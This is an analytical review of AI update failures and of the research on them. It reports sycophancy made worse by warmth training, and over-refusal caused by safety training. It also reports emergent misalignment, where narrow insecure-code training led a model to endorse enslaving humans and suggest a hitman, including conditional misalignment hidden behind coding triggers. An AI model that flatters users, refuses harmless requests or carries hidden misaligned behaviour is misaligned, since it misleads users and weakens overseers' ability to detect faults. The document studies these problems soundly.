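A third view is that the distress reveals a fault in the original product. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers train models to win approval in brief exchanges, although people use them for months. Features that attract users at first may not benefit them later, and may even harm them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to withdrawal by the company as one of the companions' own harmful traits. OpenAI presented reduced unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself.

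Grief is poor evidence of harm, though, because people also grieve for things that were good for them, such as pets. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things, the users expected to mourn their companion (64 out of 100) more than a favourite app, brand or car, but less than a pet (75). De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient.

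To find out whether the old behaviour was harmful, researchers would have to follow people for about a year and compare those who lost a companion with similar people who kept theirs. If those who lost a companion ended up less lonely, the third view would be right. Existing research on companion use is mixed. Do and colleagues cite experiments in which companions reduced loneliness, but also a long trial in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and dependence.

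It seems reasonable to call the distress a failure when the company could have avoided it without leaving people in danger. By that standard, Replika's sudden worldwide removal was a failure, and so was the first removal of GPT-4o, which OpenAI partly reversed within days. GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 is harder to judge, because OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and nobody knows how much harm the model was still causing.

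### Notice, gradual change and a choice of version

In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. To test the effect of offering a choice of version, they also told half of the users that they could return to the old one. The table shows how much users expected to mourn, as an average score out of 100.

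| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but by less than a quarter. It increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Participants were reacting to an imagined update, so the experiment can't show how much a real option would help.

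Letting users choose a version also keeps the old behaviour in use, which is unacceptable if that behaviour is dangerous. Luka's compromise limited this problem by letting only existing users go back, so the old version could not attract new people who would later be hurt by losing it.

The evidence on advance notice is mixed. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached participants. In Do and colleagues' own Reddit data, poor communication was not associated with a larger immediate reaction, but expressions of depression grew about 1.4% a day faster afterwards.

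Practical help, such as exporting conversations or temporary access to the old model, was more clearly associated with fewer lonely posts. Without it, the immediate rise in the odds of lonely posts was 49% larger, a gap that would close in about ten days at the measured rate. With only 19 events, a few unusual cases could have produced this result.

Comparing users' reactions to GPT-4o's two removals would not isolate the effect of advance notice. Users had about two weeks' warning only before the second removal, but those still using the model in February 2026 were probably the most attached to it, and they had already been through one removal. Either factor could also explain a difference in reactions.

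Gradual change has the least evidence behind it. None of the studies described here compared it with sudden change. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, write that no platform has deliberately designed how a relationship with a chatbot should end. Their proposals include gradual "sunset modes" and reviews of the psychological impact before major updates, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*

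A company could run that comparison by switching some users at once and others over several weeks, then surveying both groups for months. The slower change might be easier to bear but could be harder to notice. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users trying to preserve their companions by writing new instructions or moving them to another service. Someone whose companion changed a little each day might not realise they needed to do this until the old personality had gone.

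## Controlled experiments on how narrow changes spread

Unlike studies of users, a controlled experiment can isolate the effect of one change. Researchers usually alter a copy of a model by *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training on a few thousand examples. Such experiments have now tested several changes like those behind the public failures: making a chatbot warmer, adding diversity to image requests, training a model on one narrow task, and teaching a model to refuse requests.

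### Training models to be warmer

ChatGPT's swings in tone raise the question of whether making a model friendlier makes it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer and counted their mistakes.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a preprint, describes an experiment that began with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. The researchers removed explicit material, sorted the rest by type of request and sampled equally from each type, which left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in a warmer style. It was instructed to "preserve all factual details", but also to reassure users and validate their feelings.

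The five models, which ranged from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The researchers used the versions from after two passes through the examples, because further training barely made the models warmer. To measure warmth, they had a small language model estimate whether an answer was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". People also rated the trained models' answers as warmer.

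Each original and warm model then answered 1,625 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, all with checkable answers. The researchers also added sentences about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or what was at stake, and sometimes a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the question included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
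|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract's larger range, 10 to 30 points, fits the worst combinations of model and question better than the averages. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. In a web summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) adds that most models dismiss the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm model might call it "an interesting response".

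Several controls make it less likely that something other than warmth caused the gap. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

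The most important control was cold fine-tuning. The researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' rates to 13 points below them. So training on these conversations didn't by itself cause the errors.

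Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. The instructions called for validation, so the model could have learned from the examples to agree as well as to sound friendly. Researchers could separate the two effects by training another copy on answers that are friendly but never validate anything.

### Warmth, or training in general?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning on chat logs that don't resemble the test questions. They prepared 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three small models on either the original answers or warm rewrites.

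| Model and test | Change after training on original answers (points) | Change after training on warm answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, misconceptions | −9 | −9 |
| Llama, general knowledge | −2 | −6 |
| Qwen, misconceptions | −9 | −6 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | −5 | −9 |
| DeepSeek, misconceptions | −3 | −2 |
| DeepSeek, general knowledge | −14 | −5 |

Training on the original answers did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. This is a serious objection, but the two sets of results are compatible. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their smallest model lost general knowledge. The models in the cold control whose sizes are public all had at least 32 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning may damage small models whatever the tone, while the damage in larger models may come from warmth. Nobody has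 yet run both controls on the same models.

Shi and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, Llama resisted the user's view on only 3.7% of their test questions, so it could hardly get worse.

Their second experiment provides some evidence that training models to be warm makes them less honest under pressure. They trained three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. One copy of each model got warm answers throughout, and another got answers in a tone suited to each subject, such as firm answers where a user was seeking agreement. Scores for honesty under pressure fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three warm models. With the varied tone, the score fell by 8 points in one model and 6 in another, and rose by 20 in the third. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The varied tone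 also lowered Llama's score for writing code by 11 points, and Qwen gave safe answers 8 points less often.

Telling a model to adopt a manner in the system prompt has less predictable effects than training it to. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, instructions to be warm usually did less harm than training, though one model lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. It also reports that most models became less sycophantic when they adopted any character at all. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), four personas had similar accuracy on neutral questions. After users repeatedly challenged the answers, an objective persona was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona.

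The closest public parallel is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which ChatGPT did well on ordinary tests but agreed with users too readily. OpenAI trained that update with reward signals, including users' ratings, whereas the researchers trained their models to copy friendly answers. OpenAI's later efforts to make GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 warmer are closer to the experiment in purpose. The company reported no rise in sycophancy after making GPT-5 warmer. This is possible because OpenAI can reward accuracy at the same time. The researchers' only safeguard for accuracy was asking GPT-4o to keep the facts unchanged.

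### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

After the Gemini controversy, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of adding a diversity instruction to requests for historical pictures. Google had stopped Gemini from drawing people, so the researchers tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion instead.

The researchers compiled 756 test cases, each a group of people in a historical event, and used Wikipedia to establish who had taken part. Race was the subject of 600 cases and gender the subject of the rest. Two people checked a sample and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then requested pictures of each group's faces, both without any instruction to show a range of people and with one of two such instructions. Software assigned every face to one of seven racial categories.

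A picture scores a point for each category it correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. It gets five of the seven categories right, or 71%, and shows two groups too many. The table gives DALL·E 3's average results for race, with ranges covering the two wordings of the instruction.

| Request to DALL·E 3 | Categories correct | Surplus groups per picture |
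|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8% | 1.5–1.6 |
| Instruction plus facts recalled by a language model | 60.9–66.1% | 1.5–1.8 |
| Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

The diversity instruction lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about eight points, or a little over half a category per picture, and Stable Diffusion's by three to five points. Even without the instruction, DALL·E 3 drew too many groups on average. Misclassified faces may explain some of this excess, but DALL·E 3 may also have been rewriting the prompts itself, in which case the first row understates the full effect of diversity instructions.

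Adding facts from Wikipedia more than made up for the accuracy lost to the diversity instruction. Facts that a language model recalled unaided were less reliable, and with one wording, accuracy stayed below the level without any instruction. Step-by-step reasoning could also fail, because the language model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event, then follow the diversity instruction and plan to change that.

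Looking up facts requires a search and another language model for each request. Wan and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion couldn't produce meaningful pictures from the longer prompts. More importantly, every test case was historical, so a method that simply cancelled the diversity instruction would also have scored well. The results therefore don't show whether the remedy would preserve variety for requests like "a firefighter".

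Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles its public case, because Gemini very likely added similar words to users' requests. But the researchers added one fixed phrase to every request, while Google's instructions remain unknown and may have applied to only some requests. Gemini also refused requests, but the experiment had no chatbot that could do this.

### A narrow lesson in insecure code

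Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, and did so more than 80% of the time.

The model's behaviour also changed beyond code. It told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of unrelated questions, 20% of its answers were *misaligned* (harmful or contrary to what its developers wanted), compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

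Three similar kinds of training did not have this effect. One copy of the model learned to write secure code, and another to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. Since the code was the same, the researchers suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind it.

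The 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting answers, so it overstates how often the model misbehaved in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. However, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, and asking for answers in a code-like format increased the rate.

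Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently more misaligned. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, but the test included questions about harm and safety, so the behaviour had to generalise less. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect fragile. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

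The reason the harm spreads is still unsettled, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a model that had never had safety training. They also discuss evidence that training on insecure code strengthens features inside the model associated with a toxic character, and that these features then affect its other answers.

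*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) mentions the further explanation that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller adjustment than becoming harmful in one subject. The rule "give harmful answers" fits the training examples just as well as "give harmful answers only about code", and it doesn't require the model to learn an exception.

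Grok's praise of Hitler looks like emergent misalignment, but xAI blamed written instructions, and there is no good evidence that it had trained Grok on a narrow set of harmful answers. ChatGPT's goblins are a better match, because training for one personality also changed answers given outside that personality. Still, OpenAI was rewarding a playful style, whereas Betley and colleagues trained their model only to imitate harmful answers. In follow-up work they describe, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code, and a company's narrow fix is usually a small part of its training data.

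### Containing the spread

The simplest proposal is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and looked for the last copy without measurable misalignment. In five of the seven cases where insecure code had caused misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. They couldn't save GPT-4o at intermediate points, but training it with much smaller adjustments removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

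Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about stopping training early, because their model kept getting better at the task after misalignment had begun to appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule and found no strong runs that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can often avoid the side effect by giving up a tenth of the improvement, but may not be able to avoid it while keeping all of the improvement. But with the medical advice, stopping early never avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the improvement.

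Kaczér and colleagues compared methods that change the training itself. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives each method's reduction in misaligned answers to general questions, averaged across the four subjects. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Method | Reduction | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
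| Penalise departures from the original model | 91% | The model couldn't learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| Add an "evil" signal inside the model during training, then remove it | 97% | The model stopped improving when trained on mathematics by reward |
| Tell the model during training that it is an evil assistant | 42% | Much of the misalignment remained |
| Mix in 5% ordinary good examples, chosen at random | 87% | Answers became less coherent as the share increased |
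| Mix in 5% good examples that misaligned models find unlikely | 94% | Someone must first train misaligned models to select the examples |

When an "evil" signal added during training already supplies the bad trait, training puts less pressure on the model to develop it. In the mathematics test, ordinary reward training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the signal added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the signal's strength.

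Mixing in selected good examples looks like the best compromise, but a model can pass the usual tests and still have the fault. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The models seemed well behaved on standard questions, whatever the proportion of insecure code. When the system prompt mentioned coding, they gave misaligned answers again, more often if they had been trained on more insecure code. The 94% reduction on general questions may therefore overstate how much of the fault the selected examples removed.

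Mitigations of this kind seem to help somewhat even when a trigger is present. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that three of them reduced misaligned answers in those contexts too. But in settings without emergent misalignment, it also cites a finding that telling models to misbehave during training made two of six more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

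### Safety training and harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones that look similar. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters withstood more than 90% of harmful requests after safety training, but refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose above 20%. A smaller model's chance of refusing ordinary requests reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training.

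The paper attributes this to similarity. Training a model to refuse one request more often also makes it more likely to refuse requests it represents similarly, but to a lesser degree. In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of refusing any request, and training raises the log-odds of refusal, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 5 for "How do I kill my neighbour?" The log-odds for another request rise by 5 × s, where s is its similarity to that question on a scale from 0 to 1.

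| Request | Similarity (s) | Chance of refusal before | Chance of refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? | 1.0 | 5% | 89% |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | 0.6 | 5% | 51% |
| How do I bake bread? | 0.1 | 5% | 8% |

Safety training can teach models to refuse harmless requests even when every training example is labelled correctly. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that occurs in harmful requests, and they propose accounting for that wording during safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) partly attributes the problem to stock refusal sentences, which training repeatedly pairs with the same surface wording.

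*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) divides existing remedies into those that change what a model learns to refuse and those that adjust its internal activity. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* takes the first approach by adding a stage before safety training to teach the model to separate harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. In the invented example, the model would come to treat killing a neighbour and killing a program as less similar, so it could refuse the first request and answer the second. Testing such a remedy again requires measuring the rates of both needless refusals and harmful answers, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures together.

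GPT-5.2's refusal to help with long-distance archery fits this pattern, since the request shared words like "target" and "range" with requests about weapons. Gemini's refusal to draw a white family might have had a similar cause. But the experiments used small models and trained them mainly to refuse, whereas companies also reward helpful answers. In a full product, a separate filter may block the request, rather than the model.

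Refusal training also doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.2 comforted people who weren't upset. Shi and colleagues found a closer parallel when they added emotional sentences to medical questions. A Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering. The result shows that a habit of responding to emotion can reduce accuracy, but because the researchers hadn't trained the model themselves, it doesn't show which part of Llama's training produced the habit.

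## Would wider review have prevented these failures?

People who blame narrow review for these failures usually rely on three premises:

1. The company could have detected the failure before release.
2. Its reviews did not look for that kind of failure.
3. A system-level review would have found it at an acceptable cost.

Even if all three are true, wider review would have prevented the failure only if the company had been willing to act on what its reviewers found, which is doubtful in several of these cases.

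### What reviewers could have known

The right test is easy to name once a fault is public, so it is fairer to ask whether a reviewer had a reason to run it beforehand.

There was strong reason to think wider review would have prevented ChatGPT's flattery. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) described complaints that the March 27 update had made the chatbot fawning. The article appeared on April 22, two days before OpenAI began releasing an update that made the problem worse. Some employees had worried about related harms for years. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

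Google could also have learned from OpenAI, which had already published its mistakes with rewriting image requests. Hateful threads are common on X, so someone testing a chatbot built to reply there should have thought of them.

Engineers can compare how often every word appears in the answers of an old and a new version of a model, which can reveal changes nobody would have thought to test for, such as more mentions of goblins. OpenAI checked particular words after releasing GPT-5.1, saw the rise in "goblin" and judged it minor. That judgement was reasonable at the time, so even a well-designed check might not have led anyone to act.

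### Four gaps in the reviews

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all had some kind of review. Four gaps probably explain how most of the failures got through. Sometimes nobody measured the behaviour that went wrong. Sometimes engineers separately tested changes that did harm in combination, or tested in a setting unlike the public product. Sometimes managers overruled a warning from staff. The table gives the most likely gap for each failure where the evidence points to one.

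| Failure | Most likely gap | What would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's historical pictures | Nobody measured accuracy on historical requests | A few dozen historical requests |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Nobody measured it, and managers overruled testers' doubts | A sycophancy test that could block the launch |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | Unknown, because xAI hasn't described its tests | Hostile threads, with every instruction that would be live |
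| Claude Code's lower default effort | None of the four | A trial with customers |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness | The test setting differed from normal use | Several messages after an hour's break |
| Claude Code's word limit | The evaluations were too narrow, and other prompt changes contributed | The broader evaluations Anthropic ran later |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Nobody measured it before release | Word counts for the old and new versions |

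The second gap is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model before launch. Its reviewers therefore tested the combination that flattered people, but had no measure of flattery. A company also doesn't have to test every combination. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, but users receive only one of them. Engineers need to test the others only if they are looking for the cause of a problem.

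A harder problem is that some of the instructions come from users. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that staff read records of their own work with Claude Code and found that a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, saved instructions and the user's request clashed. Testing only the company's prompt would miss such conflicts.

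More tests wouldn't necessarily help when warnings are overruled, because the problem is who has the authority to act on them. The statistics blog post *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) notes that OpenAI's signals about personality could not block a launch, unlike its tests for catastrophic risks. Managers were also weighing people's judgments of ChatGPT's tone against a number they cared about. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success by April 2025, and the flattering version did well on it.

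Claude Code's lower default effort doesn't fit any of the four gaps, because Anthropic had measured the loss of quality and only misjudged what customers would prefer.

The second premise is therefore mostly true. The evidence for it is strongest for GPT-4o and Claude Code's forgetfulness, but there is too little information to judge whether it holds for Grok.

### OpenAI's promises

After the flattery, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to get feedback from volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

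OpenAI did at least part of this. It published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025, and by March 2026 it was also testing long conversations with simulated users, which may reveal faults that a single answer doesn't show. But its later system cards leave out sycophancy scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the test still affects launches. OpenAI hasn't publicly named an update it blocked because of the model's personality.

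GPT-5.3 Instant is the closest thing to a public test of the promise. OpenAI disclosed the model's regressions on sexual content and self-harm but launched it anyway, partly because a trial with real users had not shown the self-harm problem. In April 2025, OpenAI had also given good results from users more weight than a warning. The evidence was better this time, because OpenAI checked users' conversations for the fault itself and not just for signs that people liked the answers. Launching may have been the right decision, since GPT-5.2's needless refusals were also a problem. But wider review won't prevent every regression if a company can see one and reasonably accept it.

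A sycophancy test could also miss subtle flattery if a company trains its models against similar tests. Adler told Fortune that a model might learn to avoid flattery only where it would be obvious.

Commercial pressure also continued after the new promises. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

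### xAI's promises

xAI made its promises in May 2025, after the posts about "white genocide". Its statement, quoted by IT-Online, said that someone had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. The company would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It would also publish Grok's prompts, so that the public could comment on every change, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI didn't explain how the person had got such extensive access. Without that explanation, outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would close the gap.

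Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. xAI had published its prompts by then, but this didn't prevent the failure. According to Czopek, the instruction about politically incorrect claims was in the public version before the antisemitic posts, but nobody can predict from one sentence how a model will behave in thousands of threads. The published history was also incomplete, as Willison noticed.

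The promised review might not have helped even if xAI had carried it out. By xAI's account, the July failure began when a change to other software brought back old instructions. A rule requiring approval for prompt edits doesn't cover an engineer who accidentally changes the prompt while editing other software. To catch this, reviewers would have had to check the complete text the software sent to the model.

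The effect of round-the-clock monitoring is hard to see. In May, before the monitoring team existed, xAI dealt with the problem after a few hours, according to heise online. In July the restored instructions were live for 16 hours. The comparison is rough, because the worst posts may have started well after the instructions returned, and xAI hasn't confirmed that the team was working by July. Even so, strange answers about Jewish executives had been public since July 5, and a team watching for bad answers should have noticed them.

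After July, xAI made similar promises. It said it had restructured the system and would publish the new prompt, Engadget reports. When Grok 4 began to search for Musk's opinions, xAI wrote that it had "tweaked the prompts", shared the details and was monitoring for further problems, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). This is a policy of repairing faults after users find them, and xAI didn't mention any test that a new prompt must pass before release. xAI seemed to accept that publishing prompts was not enough. When someone called for openness about its other ways of controlling Grok, Babuschkin replied "Good point", according to The Decoder (2025).

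### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's promises were the most specific, and they closely matched the faults it had found. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue removing lines one at a time to measure their effects. More of its staff would use exactly the version that customers had. Any change that might make Claude less capable would go through a trial period and reach customers gradually.

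Some evidence suggests that Anthropic followed through. In July 2026 two members of the Claude Code team, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, described their methods to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The system prompt has an owner who must approve every change, and different models have different prompts. When asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved the results, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

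Wu said the team mainly tests whether Claude completes programming tasks correctly. It is adding tests for behaviour that annoys people, such as Claude Code telling them to go to sleep, or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. The team chooses these tests by ranking complaints. This is sensible, but it means customers will usually be the first to find a new kind of fault.

The same month, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of the prompt for its newest models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The word limit had also passed several weeks of tests. The later result is more convincing if the tests are now broader, as Anthropic promised, but coding tests can't measure whether people find Claude more irritating.

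Ablations do need fewer attempts when the prompt is shorter. Detecting a drop from 60% to 57% takes about 2,070 attempts per prompt, by the calculation given earlier for the word limit. If a prompt had 50 lines, testing it whole and then with each line removed would take a minimum of 51 × 2,070, or about 106,000, attempts for every model. With 10 lines, the minimum would be about 23,000.

Anthropic increasingly relies on Claude for review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that nobody on the team has a complete picture of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. No team of people could spare the time to do that for routine changes, so automation weakens the objection that wide review takes too much time.

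The number of review rounds matters less than what the reviewer examines. The clearing bug arose from the interaction of three parts of the system, and the automated reviewer found it only when it was given the code for the surrounding parts. Wu said that when a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the examples on which it tests the reviewer. That should stop similar bugs getting through again, but it gives less assurance about new kinds.

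There is less public evidence about the trial periods and gradual releases, and Anthropic hasn't said how many harmful changes its new procedures have stopped. *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, published by The Decoder, links changes such as the lower default effort to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. If that is right, Anthropic will still be tempted to reduce the computing power Claude uses, and the new procedures will have to catch the reductions that harm quality too much.

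### How many tests a rare fault needs

Some faults are too rare for any affordable test to find. If a fault appears in each independent trial with probability p, the chance that n trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this chance down to 5%, the number of trials must be

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The last column of the table assumes, very conservatively, that each of them received only one answer a week.

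| Chance of the fault per answer | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Occurrences per week among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 500 |

A company that ran 30,000 test questions would probably miss a fault that appeared 500 times in the first week after release. Seeing a fault once also does not establish a regression, because the old version may have had the same fault. If the old version gives a certain kind of bad answer 0.1% of the time and the new one 0.2%, engineers need about 23,500 answers from each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

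*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer can use a few thousand queries to predict the worst case among many more. The method estimates how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities, which rises predictably as the number of queries grows. The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. A developer still has to specify the harmful behaviour first, so the method wouldn't have helped OpenAI with a habit nobody was measuring.

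This arithmetic is a good objection to the claim that review can prevent every failure, but it applies to few of the cases here. Most of their faults appeared often once someone gave the system the right input. Under the simple rewriting rule described for Gemini, one request for four German soldiers would have revealed the problem 624 times out of 625. Claude Code lost its reasoning in every session that ran for at least two turns after an hour's break. A million ordinary test tasks would have missed this because none would have included such a break. The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they didn't for the clearing bug.

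The people most at risk from a flattering chatbot, by contrast, are rare. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

OpenAI's A/B test in April may have been much larger than that. If it covered 0.1% of 500 million users, about 350 participants would have shown such signs at the later rate. The test may therefore have included many vulnerable people without revealing any harm to them, because OpenAI was looking at ratings and return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Better measurement would have helped more than a larger test.

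### Releasing quickly and reversing quickly

Another objection is that long reviews delay every update, including the good ones, while relying on fast rollbacks causes problems only when an update fails. The best example of a fast rollback is xAI's reversal of its February 2025 edit about Musk's critics as soon as users pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," Babuschkin wrote, according to Fortune (2025).

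The two costs can be compared. Suppose a review adds d days to every update, and each day of delay loses a benefit B. A fraction q of updates has a serious fault, the review catches a fraction r of those faults, and a fault that gets through does harm H per day for t days. The review is worth its cost if

q × r × t × H > d × B.

In an invented example, one update in 20 has a serious fault, a week's review catches half of these faults, and a missed fault lasts four days. The left side is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 × H, or 0.1 × H, and the right side is 7 × B. The review is worthwhile only if a day of the fault does more than 70 times as much harm as a day of the update does good. If the company can reverse a fault in four hours, that threshold rises to 1,680 times. Companies with fast rollback therefore have a case for shorter reviews, especially when delaying an update would leave people exposed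 to a harmful fault that it fixes.

The weak point in practice is t, the time a fault lasts. OpenAI's rollback took about a day, but the company needed the weekend to decide it was necessary. The fault that made Claude Code forget its reasoning lasted 15 days because Anthropic had trouble finding the cause. Both companies relied heavily on complaints. Users complain quickly when a chatbot is ridiculous but are slower to report a fault that is pleasant or hard to describe, and a person with a delusion who likes the chatbot's answers may never complain.

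Rollback also can't undo everything. Someone who stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice isn't helped by better advice the following week. OpenAI couldn't return to a good version of GPT-4o without losing improvements in mathematics and coding. It also couldn't remove the goblins from GPT-5.5 by rolling back, because they were already in the model it was about to release.

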